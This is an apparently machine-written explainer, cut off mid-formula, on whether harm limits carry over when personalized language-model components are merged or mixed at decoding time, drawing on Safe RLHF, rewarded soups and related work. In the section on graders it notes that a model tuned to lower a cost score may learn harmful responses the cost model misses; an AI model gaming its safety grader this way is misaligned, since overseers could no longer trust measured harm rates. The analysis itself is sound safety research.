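# Whether safety constraints survive weight interpolation and decoding-time mixing of personal objectives

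## How a model is adapted to a user by mixing

Companies usually tune a single version of a large language model for the public, although one user may want short answers and another may want jokes. Personalization by mixing is a family of methods for serving both users without training a separate model for each person. The provider tunes a few component models, each for one preference, and blends them in proportions that suit the user.

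Providers also set limits on what their models may say, for instance that at most 2% of responses to a set of test prompts may be harmful. A team can check whether each component meets such a limit, but the user gets responses from the blend, and whether the blend also meets it depends on how the components are combined.

### A model as a policy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. The program then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human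 Feedback*, a textbook on tuning, sets out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The distribution π is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the probabilities assigned to an agent's possible actions in a given situation. Here an action is either a whole response or a single token of one. Much of the difficulty arises because limits on harm apply to whole responses, while several of the mixing methods act on one token at a time.

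A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its policy. Llama 2 7B, which appears in many experiments in this field, has about seven billion of them. Changing the parameters changes the policy, but the relation is nonlinear, and nobody can tell what the effect will be by inspecting the numbers, so one has to run the changed model to find out what it does.

### Tuning toward one preference

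Tuning for a preference usually starts with a reward model, which gives a response a score r(x, y). Developers train it on comparisons in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They fit the scores so that the probability of the judge preferring the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. If a response leads by one point, the judge should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The judge can apply any standard. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge by one preference at a time, such as conciseness.

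Developers then tune a language model to earn a high reward. They don't let it chase reward without restraint, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model pushed hard enough will find responses that score well and read badly. The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is the saved model that tuning started from. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

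average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the tuned model's responses, and it is zero only if the two policies agree. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model and reduces the influence of the reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which most of the theory of mixing relies on:

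π_tuned(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and the constant Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Lambert derives it by first combining the two terms of the objective, both averages over responses from π, into a single average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Inserting Z shows that this average equals the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, the optimal π is the right-hand side. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model during decoding (the step-by-step generation of text), reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier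 and notes that the solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

Suppose the reference model assigns 50% probability to each of two responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The probability of the better response rises to 55% with β = 5, 73% with β = 1, and 88% with β = 0.5.

The formula contains no term for harm unless the reward includes one. For example, a reference model might answer some prompt harmfully 1% of the time, and a playfulness reward might happen to score the harmful responses 1 and the harmless ones 0. At β = 0.5, tuning would multiply the odds of a harmful response by e², about 7.4, raising the harmful share from 1% to 6.9%. Starting from a safe model therefore doesn't guarantee a safe component, so the developer has to check each component or constrain its training.

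The formula describes an ideal, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that this sum is nearly impossible to compute. Real tuning adjusts parameters step by step and only gets near the solution, so any guarantee that assumes perfectly tuned components is subject to the resulting error.

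### Why providers mix

The direct way to serve a user who cares about several things is to tune a model on a weighted sum of rewards. With rewards r₁ for conciseness and r₂ for playfulness, the sum is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where the weights are normally non-negative and sum to one. Every new pair of weights requires a new training run. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that this cannot scale, because a small change in preference can greatly change the best model. A provider would need to train models on a fine grid of weightings, with practically one network for each possible preference.

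Jang and colleagues worked with three dimensions of preference (expertise, informativeness and style) and two opposed options in each, so six components can serve eight kinds of user. The saving seems small at that size, but with ten such dimensions, 20 components can serve 1,024 kinds of user. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number of components grows only linearly.

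The problem grows when weights vary by degree, because more mixtures are possible. In steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 weightings, three allow 66, and sixteen allow more than three million. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, built shared libraries this large or larger, with 16 components for story writing, 21 for image captions and 29 for summaries of radiology reports.

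Few users can give numerical weights for their preferences, such as 0.3 for brevity, so Shen and colleagues inferred the weights from each user's choices between pairs of outputs. Most of the users were simulated by language models given a written description of a persona. After 100 choices per persona, the personas preferred their own mixture to an equal blend of all components in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for captions and 64% for stories. The method did not require training a model for any persona. This complicates safety testing, because the provider doesn't know which mixture it will serve until the user has made these choices, and so cannot single out that mixture for testing beforehand.

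Developers also average models outside personalization research. Lambert gives Command A, a commercial model from Cohere, as an example of training specialized models and then merging their parameters, in that case to combine skills in one product.

### Three places to mix

A language model uses its parameters to compute next-token probabilities, and a decoding procedure uses those probabilities to produce text. A provider can intervene at any of these points by merging parameters, combining the outputs of several models, or steering one model with rewards during decoding. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) covers all three methods. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds another, in which a separate model rewrites the finished response.

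Weight merging takes a weighted average of the component models' parameters, number by number, to make a new model: θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂. Rewarded soups and personalized soups use this method. The components must share an architecture and a starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why the starting point matters. Shuffling a network's internal units, along with their connections, leaves its behavior unchanged, so two networks trained from scratch may do the same job with their units in unrelated orders. Averaging them then combines unrelated units. Models tuned from one pretrained model keep their units in the same order and usually stay close enough together for an average to work.

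At run time there is only the merged model, which takes as much compute to run as any single component. A user with different mixing weights needs a new merge but no training. The mixing weights control the model's parameters and affect its behavior only indirectly. A model with w = 0.5 on each of two components has parameters halfway between theirs, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be half as playful, or that its harmfulness will be the average of theirs.

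Logit mixing combines the components' next-token probabilities and leaves the components themselves unchanged. All the components run on the same text. At each step, the program averages their log-probabilities using the mixing weights, rescales the result into probabilities, and picks the next token from them. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the concise component gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the playful one gives them 50% each. Equal weights yield 75% and 25%. Averaging the probabilities themselves would yield 70% and 30%; averaging logarithms favors tokens that no component gives a very low probability. Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, works this way. The components can differ in size and architecture but must share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens.

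Decoding-time mixing has to run every component for every token. Memory use need not grow as fast as computation. If the components are low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a common model, the provider can keep one copy of the large model in memory along with the adapters.

**Scores that guide decoding.** Guided decoding keeps one frozen model and changes its next-token probabilities with scores. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: one reward model per objective scores the partial response at every step, and the user supplies a weight for each. An ordinary reward model, which scores finished responses, won't do without some adaptation. One solution is a scorer that is itself a language model and whose log-probabilities serve as token-by-token rewards. In the GenARM method, as *UniARM* (2026)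 restates it, the next token y_t gets a probability proportional to

π_base(y_t) · q₁(y_t)^(w₁/β) · q₂(y_t)^(w₂/β),

where π_base is the frozen model and q₁ and q₂ are the scorers' probabilities for that token, all given the same preceding text. The shape is that of the closed form above, applied one token at a time. It also looks a lot like logit mixing with an extra component, and the boundary between the two methods is thin. What differs in practice is what the provider can test in advance. A component model writes responses that a team can grade for harm, whereas a scorer is there to shift another model's choices, and testing it alone says little about the text that results.

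In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the resources needed to run several such methods on Llama 2 7B with three objectives. The table below shows their figures relative to a merged model, which is set to 1.0. The figures for guided decoding come from ARGS and PAD, which each kept about 14 billion parameters in memory, roughly twice the size of the base model.

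| Where the mixing happens | What the parts must share | What runs for each token | Cost relative to one merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Architecture and starting point | One merged model | 1.0 |
| Next-token probabilities | Tokenizer | Every component | About 3.1 |
| Scores that guide decoding | A way to score the base model's partial text | One model plus its scorers | About 2.0 to 3.0 |

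More hardware can reduce the delay. *MATO* (2026) reports on a decoding-time method that makes a separate pass through the model for each preference. The passes took 0.12 to 0.15 seconds per token when run in parallel, compared with 0.16 seconds when run one after another, rising to 0.56 as preferences were added. Speed alone therefore doesn't determine which method a provider will pick, and an auditor may encounter any of them.

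### A concise component and a playful one

Suppose a provider has tuned two components from the same reference model, rewarding one for conciseness and the other for playfulness. Jang and colleagues used similar preferences, one for responses that are "concise and to the point" and another for responses that are "friendly, witty, funny, and humorous". The provider has run both components on the same large set of prompts, including some requests for dangerous help, and graded the responses. Each component gave a harmful response at most 2% of the time. A user now wants half of each, so w = (0.5, 0.5).

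A trivial way to honor that wish would be to toss a coin for each prompt and let the winning component write the whole response. The harm rate would then be the average of the two components' rates, and since neither exceeds 2%, the average wouldn't either. But the user would get dry answers to some prompts and jokes in response to others, never a short answer with some wit in it. To get that, the provider has to merge the parameters, mix the logits or steer a model with both rewards. Each of these methods creates a new policy, which can favor responses that both components seldom give. The provider has tested only the two components, so it doesn't know whether the new policy's harm rate also stays within 2%.

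## Stating the constraint before anything is mixed

Before blending the concise and playful components, the provider has to decide where its 2% limit on harmful responses applies. It could treat harmlessness as one more component with its own mixing weight, impose the limit on every component during training, or enforce a rule on the mixture's output.

### A mixing weight is not a limit

Suppose the provider tunes an extra component for harmlessness and lets each user divide a total weight of one among all the components. A user who asks for half concise and half playful has set the weight on harmlessness to zero, perhaps without thinking about harm. A user who keeps some weight on harmlessness still reduces it by raising the other weights. Harmlessness is then a preference that the user can trade for other qualities, whereas a constraint would rule out certain policies whatever weights the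 user chose.

The provider might fix the weight instead of letting the user choose it. It would then tune toward r − λc, where r is the reward, c is a harm score (here 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one), and the safety multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tested seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high multipliers improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Moderate multipliers of 1 and 2 still did worse than one that changed during training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, used a multiplier to pick the best of several sampled responses. Below a critical value, the average harm score exceeded the allowed limit, and at zero the responses were highly harmful. Above that value,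 the responses stayed within the limit but were less helpful than they could have been.

A fixed penalty coefficient arguably amounts to a constraint, but the limit it corresponds to depends on the reward, which changes from user to user in a personalized system. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proves that for every positive coefficient there is a limit τ at which the penalized and constrained problems have the same best policies, provided that the set of policies is convex and some policy stays strictly within the limit.

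In the earlier example, a playfulness reward that favored harmful responses by one point raised the harm rate on a prompt from 1% to 6.9% at β = 0.5. With a penalty of 0.65, tuning multiplies the odds of harm by only e^((1 − 0.65)/0.5), about 2, and the harm rate is just under 2%. For a user whose playfulness reward counts twice as much, tuning with the same penalty multiplies the odds by e^((2 − 0.65)/0.5), about 15, and the harm rate is 13%. The provider would have to raise the penalty to 1.65 to get back under the limit. Chittepu and colleagues calibrate the penalty on a small set of prompts at decoding time instead of guessing it.

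### Constraining the components or the output

The concise and playful components each meet the 2% limit, so in this example the provider has constrained the components. This adds no overhead at run time, and any copy of the weights keeps the constraint's effects. However, the limit applies to the two components separately, and this user will only talk to a mixture of them.

A rule on the output applies to the text the user gets, whatever the mixing weights. A program might score every finished response and withhold the bad ones, or block certain tokens while the mixture writes. This takes computation for every response, and the rule can only catch what its score recognizes. It also doesn't apply when someone runs the weights without the program. A provider can combine an output rule with a constraint in training. Dai and colleagues built their constraint into training and still recommended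 checks before and after generation.

### What "at most 2%" can mean

The limit also needs a precise meaning. In the table, x is a prompt, y is a response, τ = 0.02 is the budget, N is the number of test prompts, and δ is the risk of error the provider accepts.

| Guarantee | Formula | Meaning for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ | Averaged over prompts and responses, the probability of harm is at most 2% |
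| Stated confidence | Pr(E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ | With δ = 0.1, the procedure releases a model that exceeds 2% at most one time in ten |
| Almost-sure safety | Pr(c(x, y) = 0) = 1 | The probability of a harmful response is zero, which is stricter than 2% |
| Benchmark pass rate | (number of i with c(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 0)/N ≥ 1 − τ | At least 98% of the N test responses were harmless |

### Expected cost

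Safe RLHF bounds the average cost. Dai and colleagues first separated helpfulness from harmlessness, which ordinary preference data combine into one judgment. Their annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

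From these data Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Their cost is a real number, positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They then tuned a language model to

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

with the usual penalty for straying from the reference model. To solve this, they turned the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price:

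min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[r(x, y)] − λ(E[c(x, y)] − τ).

Training alternates between updating the language model to increase the whole expression and adjusting λ, which goes up if the average cost is over the limit and down if it is under. The developer therefore chooses the limit, and the procedure searches for λ. After three rounds, the share of responses that human annotators labeled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. That is a large improvement, but it would still miss a 2% limit on harmful responses to the same prompts.

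Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter goal, that no response should have a cost above zero. They constrained the average cost instead because reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee this for every possible response. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that a model can meet the average constraint and still give harmful responses. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is below zero, although the second answer is harmful. They call this "safety compensation", and it also occurred when they applied Safe RLHF to Llama 3.2 3B. The average cost was −6.92, but only 76.74% of responses were individually within the limit of zero. Their own method penalizes only the positive part of the cost, max(c,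 0), so very safe answers can't offset harmful ones. It raised the share within the limit to 91.46%.

With costs of 0 and 1, a harmless response earns no credit that could offset a harmful one. Rare prompts are still a problem. Suppose 2% of prompts ask about poisons, and a model answers all of those harmfully and everything else harmlessly. Its expected cost is exactly 2%, so it meets the limit even though it gives a harmful answer to everyone who asks about poisons.

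A 0-or-1 cost also counts an insult the same as instructions for a weapon. With a graded cost, a developer can look beyond the average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the tuned model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the tuned model's cost would be no higher at any quantile, from the median to the worst 1%. They train on a looser condition that adds up the improvements across quantiles and ignores any deterioration, so large gains on ordinary responses could in principle mask higher costs among the worst ones. Their method allows extra weight on the upper quantiles, which should reduce that risk.

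### A bound with stated confidence

Nobody can observe an average over all possible prompts. A developer has only a sample, and a model can look safe on it by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, account for this in HC-RLHF, a version of Safe RLHF with a test at the end. The procedure sets some prompts aside. On the rest it trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must stay within the budget. It then runs the finished candidate on the m held-out prompts and computes an upper bound on the expected cost:

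upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen δ. If the upper bound is within the budget, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

Suppose the provider holds out 4,000 prompts and chooses δ = 0.1. A component that gives 64 harmful responses (1.6%) has an upper bound of 1.85% and passes. One that gives 72 (1.8%) has an upper bound of 2.07% and fails, although its observed rate is below the limit.

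Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues prove that the procedure has at most a δ probability of returning a model that breaks the budget. The 90% confidence applies to repeated runs of the procedure, not to the share of responses that are safe. None of 30 trial runs with a small model returned an unsafe one. Thirty clean runs are about the minimum needed to support a failure rate below 10%.

The proof assumes that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution, which is a shaky assumption when harm is so rare that the test catches only a handful of cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative for bounded costs, doesn't need this assumption but is much stricter. On the same 4,000 prompts, it adds 1.7 percentage points to the observed rate, so a component could give at most 12 harmful responses and still pass.

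The guarantee also depends on the prompts staying the same after release. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common and users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Personalization could add to the problem, since people who choose a very playful mixture may well ask for different things than the average user.

### No harmful response at all

Almost-sure safety replaces the average with a limit that holds with probability one. Training alone can't make an ordinary language model meet this limit if it samples from all tokens. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible response, including harmful ones, can occur. Averaging parameters or log-probabilities doesn't change this, so the provider needs a rule that excludes some outputs.

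*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule. Each token can add a nonnegative cost, and the total, with later costs discounted, must stay within a budget for every response. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches among candidate continuations while tracking the remaining budget. The underlying theorem concerns a version of the problem in which exceeding the budget carries an infinite cost. If the best policy in that version has a finite expected cost, it is safe with probability one. This condition presupposes that the model has some way to finish its response within the budget.

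The working program approximates that ideal policy with a learned predictor of harm and a limited number of candidates. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety tuning, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been safety-tuned. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaking (using prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work.

### Pass rates, graders and prompts

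Those two percentages are benchmark pass rates, and so is the provider's original finding that each component was harmful at most 2% of the time. A pass rate describes one set of responses to one set of prompts. It can estimate expected cost if the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, but safety test sets seldom are. Dai and colleagues built theirs partly from red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to provoke harm. Such a set probably overstates the harm in everyday use, and it can still miss the one kind of request that matters. Even a perfect score on 3,400 randomly chosen prompts would be compatible with a true rate of almost one harmful response in a thousand.

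All these guarantees also depend on how accurately the cost is assigned. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Its error rate of about 14% is seven times the 2% budget. Tuning can make this worse, because a language model trained to lower its measured cost may learn to write harmful responses that the cost model classifies as safe.

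Graders can disagree, too. In experiments with sampled responses, Chittepu and colleagues found that a specialized cost model's scores changed clearly as the penalty for harm increased, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models, which suggests it was mostly rating overall quality. A provider that promises 2% should therefore name the grader and the prompts as well.

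### Drawing one component per conversation

The coin toss between components, mentioned earlier, extends to any mixing weights: at the start of each conversation, the program draws component i with probability wᵢ and lets it write every response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) this is a "mixed policy": the draw comes before any action and holds for the whole episode. As Le and colleagues point out, the expected cost is then the weighted average of the separate expected costs. Writing C₁ and C₂ for those of the two components,

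C_mixture = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ ≤ w₁τ + w₂τ = τ.

If the concise component is harmful 1.2% of the time and the playful one 2%, equal weights yield 1.6%. No weights can yield more than 2%, so the provider doesn't have to test any mixtures.

Almost-sure safety also carries over, since a draw between two components that never cause harm never causes harm. A bound with stated confidence carries over, but with lower confidence. If each component has a 10% risk of having passed its test wrongly, the risk that at least one did can be as high as 20%, so the provider can claim only 80% confidence that both bounds hold.

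The arithmetic works only if the component is drawn independently of the prompt. Suppose the playful component is harmful on 20% of requests for jokes, the concise one is harmful on 20% of medical questions, and each kind of request makes up 10% of the traffic. If they are otherwise harmless, each component has a harm rate of 2%. A program could reasonably send requests for jokes to the playful component and medical questions to the concise one, and its harm rate would then be 4%.

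Providers seldom want the random draw, even though it is safe. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that this kind of mixing happens between episodes and never within one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated courier. One plan always succeeds but takes 22 units of time on average, and another takes 8.5 but succeeds only 85% of the time. Choosing the fast plan with probability 65% raises the average success rate to 90.25% and takes 13.2 units of time on average. This beats the best compromise plan on both counts, but each trip is still either slow or risky. Vamplew and colleagues caution that such variable behavior won't suit every problem. They also mention a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and cares about that outcome rather than the average.

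The user who asked for half concise and half playful is in a similar position. To give that user a real blend, the provider has to combine the components inside the policy, and the cost of the averaged policy can then be higher than the average of the components' costs. This can happen because expected return is in general neither convex nor concave in the policy, according to *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024).

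## Merging weights: when the constraint carries over

Drawing one component per conversation keeps the harm rate within the limit because the overall rate is the average of the components' harm rates. Weight merging averages their parameters instead, and a network's harm rate is not a simple function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues, who proposed a merging method called rewarded soups, stated a condition under which a merged model does at least as well as the random draw. If harmlessness met that condition, the 2% limit would carry over to every merged model, and the provider could skip testing them.

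### The recipe for a rewarded soup

The method has four steps:

1. Start every component from the same pretrained model. For most of their text experiments, Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, already tuned to follow instructions.
2. Tune one component per reward, each in its own run. The runs never need to communicate, so different teams could do them.
3. Average the components' parameters, using many candidate sets of mixing weights.
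4. Choose the mixing weights afterwards. Run the candidates on some validation prompts and keep the one that scores best on the user's own reward.

If the user has already said how much each reward should count, the provider can instead use those numbers as the mixing weights. Rame and colleagues tried both ways of choosing the weights on image captions, and both came close to the best available mixture.

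The selection step uses only the user's reward, so a provider that followed the recipe exactly would serve whichever mixture scored highest on that reward, even if another candidate scored nearly as well and was much less harmful. The provider could add a harm check at this step, but it would then be testing merged models after all.

### A condition that would preserve the limit

Write R_k(θ) for the average score that a model with parameters θ earns on reward k. Hypothesis 1 of rewarded soups is that for every reward and all mixing weights,

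R_k(Σ wᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢR_k(θᵢ).

The left side is the merged model's score, and the right side is the weighted average of the components' scores. Rame and colleagues call this condition linear mode connectivity, a term they extend from work on supervised learning. It requires the merged models to lie on or above the straight line between the two components in a plot of score against mixing weight.

Now let the harmlessness score be the harm rate with a minus sign, R = −C. If it obeyed Hypothesis 1, multiplying both sides by −1 would give

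C(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂) ≤ w₁C(θ₁) + w₂C(θ₂) ≤ w₁τ + w₂τ = τ.

If the concise component is harmful 1.2% of the time and the playful one 2%, an equal merge could be harmful at most 1.6% of the time, the same rate as the random draw. This limit would apply only to the average across requests, so the merged model could still do worse than both components on some rare kind of request.

The provider needs only a weaker condition than Hypothesis 1, which is that the merged model is no more harmful than the worse of its components. In this example, an equal merge with a harm rate of 1.8% would violate Hypothesis 1 but stay within the limit.

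A second hypothesis is that the merged models are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model obtainable by the same kind of tuning could improve one reward without lowering another. This matters to the user, but it is relevant to the safety constraint only if harmlessness is one of the rewards.

### What the experiments checked

Rame and colleagues tested Hypothesis 1 on news summaries, Reddit summaries, technical answers, film reviews and a general assistant. For summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. The merged models scored above the straight line between the scores of their component models, and doubling the length of training on news summaries didn't change this. They also did about as well as models trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards. On a measure of the area left uncovered by the best trade-offs, where lower is better,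 merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340 on news, compared with 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit.

None of these tests included a separate safety score. The assistant's prompts came from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, but the reward models graded whether an answer was adequate. An experiment with a simulated walking humanoid used a "risky" reward for speed and a "cautious" one that rewarded speed but penalized large actions. Neither set a limit on falls or other accidents.

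In the captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues also scored merged models on metrics that neither component had trained on, and the merged models did better than the components there too. This is encouraging for a shared safety score, which the components also don't maximize. But the captioning metrics all compare a caption with captions written by people, so they have much more in common with one another than playfulness has with harmlessness.

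Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear mode connectivity "currently lacks full theoretical guarantees". They also endorse "personalization within bounds" and suggest that components tuned on "diverse and carefully inspected rewards" could set the bounds. That would work only if something like Hypothesis 1 held for whatever the inspection was meant to rule out.

Shi and colleagues later tuned Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, merged the three resulting models in ten proportions, and scored responses to 2,000 prompts. On harmlessness, the three models scored −1.15, 1.62 and 0.45 respectively, where higher is safer. Seven of the ten merged models scored below the weighted average of these numbers. The largest gap was for the mix of 60% helpfulness, 20% harmlessness and 20% humor, which scored −0.55 compared with a weighted average of −0.28. Helpfulness was above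 its weighted average in eight of the ten merged models, so merging seems to have favored helpfulness over harmlessness and humor.

Hypothesis 1 failed for harmlessness even though one component had been trained on that reward. The weaker condition held, since no merged model scored below the least harmless component. A limit that all three components met would therefore have survived in these ten cases. However, the scores are averages from a reward model, and a modest change in the average could accompany either a large or a small change in the share of harmful responses.

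### Why the proof doesn't cover safety

Rame and colleagues do prove a version of their hypotheses for a simplified case, in which each reward is quadratic and peaks at its own component. In Lemma 2, the reward falls off equally in every direction:

R_k(θ) = R_k(θ_k) − a_k‖θ − θ_k‖².

Here θ_k is the component tuned for reward k, and a_k is how steeply the reward falls away from it. For any weighted sum of such rewards, the best model is a weighted average of the components, where each component's mixing weight is proportional to the user's weight on reward k times a_k. If the user cares equally about two rewards and the first is three times as steep, the mixing weights should be 0.75 and 0.25.

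In Lemma 3, the steepness can differ between parameters. A single mixing weight per component then cannot suit every parameter, so the merged model falls short of the best one. The shortfall depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness for any parameter. If each component beats the other by one point on its own reward and the user weights the rewards equally, the lemma's bound on the shortfall simplifies to ¼((M − 1)/(M + 1))². This is zero when M = 1, about 0.03 points when M = 2, and 0.17 when M = 10.

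Rewards of this shape are concave, meaning they curve downward everywhere, and every concave function satisfies Hypothesis 1. Assuming concavity is fairly reasonable for a reward that a component has trained on, because training should bring the component close to the reward's peak, where a smooth function curves downward.

A harmlessness score shared by the concise and playful components is different, because neither component maximizes it. Even if the provider constrained harm while tuning them, training would normally stop reducing harm once a component met the limit and increase its reward instead. The component would then sit at the edge of the permitted region, where the harmlessness score need not curve downward as it would around a maximum. The score could just as well dip between the components and rise again.

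### A harmful model between two safe ones

A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show how this can go wrong. Let the concise component have θ = −1 and the playful one θ = 1, and let the harm rate be

C(θ) = 0.6 · exp(−4θ²).

Both components are harmful 1.1% of the time, well under the limit. Their average is θ = 0, where the harm rate is 60%.

The rewards don't indicate whether a merged model breaks the safety constraint. If the reward for conciseness is −(θ + 1)² and the reward for playfulness is −(θ − 1)², the assumptions of Lemma 2 hold exactly, so merging is provably optimal for the user. Each component has an average reward of −2 over the two objectives, while the equal merge has an average of −1, the highest any model can achieve.

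| Mixing weight on the playful component | θ | Average of the two rewards | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2.00 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | −0.9 | −1.81 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −1.64 | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.36 | 14.2% |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.16 | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 | 60.0% |

The second half of the range mirrors the first. Any mixture with a weight between about 0.04 and 0.96 exceeds the 2% limit, so almost every mixture the provider could offer is unsafe. The mixture with the highest average reward is also the most harmful.

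Steering a car around an obstacle has the same structure, with the turning angle as the parameter. One controller turns left and another turns right, and both pass the obstacle safely. Averaging their parameters gives a controller that drives straight into it.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) studied a related failure inside a single controller in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network's output normally changes continuously with its input, so if it learns to avoid an obstacle by steering left from the left side of the road and right from the right side, it has to go straight somewhere near the middle. Zou and colleagues prove that in certain problems no continuous policy can satisfy the constraints from every starting position, however it is trained. This happens, for example, when the possible starting positions surround the obstacle but the goal does not.

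In simulations by Zou and colleagues, continuous controllers appeared to satisfy the safety constraints when starting positions were picked at random, but failed when the car started within a centimeter of the center line. The team also ran a mobile robot at 0.3 meters per second toward a square obstacle. The robot got past when it started from either side but collided when it started from the middle. To fix this, they used a policy that represents several maneuvers separately and picks the most probable one instead of averaging them.

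These experiments blend starting positions, whereas merging blends the parameters of two models, so this is only an analogy, but part of the argument applies to merged controllers too. As the mixing weight moves from 0 to 1, the car's path changes continuously from passing the obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, so some merged controller in between must hit the obstacle or never get past it. Interpolating along a curve between the two sets of parameters, instead of a straight line, wouldn't avoid this.

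The comparison is looser for language models. A controller of this kind outputs one angle, but a language model outputs probabilities and can split them evenly between two safe responses, with none on anything in between. A harmful model need not lie between two safe ones, but the provider can't rule one out by testing the components. Experience with randomly chosen starting positions suggests that a few spot checks on mixtures may miss it too.

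### How close the components need to be

The two components in the one-parameter example are far apart compared with the width of the harmful region. Components that are close together leave less room for surprises. Lemma 4 of rewarded soups makes this precise for a model's outputs. Write f(x, θ) for the output on prompt x. If two components are close, then

f(x, w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂) ≈ w₁f(x, θ₁) + w₂f(x, θ₂),

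with an error on the order of the squared distance between them. The proof expands each component's output around the merged parameters. To first order, each output differs from the merged model's output in proportion to how far that component is from the merged point. In the weighted average these differences cancel, because the merged point is itself the weighted average of the components. Only second-order terms remain.

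What this implies for safety depends on what f stands for. If it is the vector of logits, Lemma 4 connects merging to logit mixing, and the provider would still need to know whether logit mixing is safe. If it is the probability of a whole response, averaging is equivalent to drawing one component at random, which is safe. The same expansion works for the harm rate itself, provided that it changes smoothly. A standard inequality for smooth functions then gives

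C(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂) ≤ w₁C(θ₁) + w₂C(θ₂) + ½w₁w₂Kd²,

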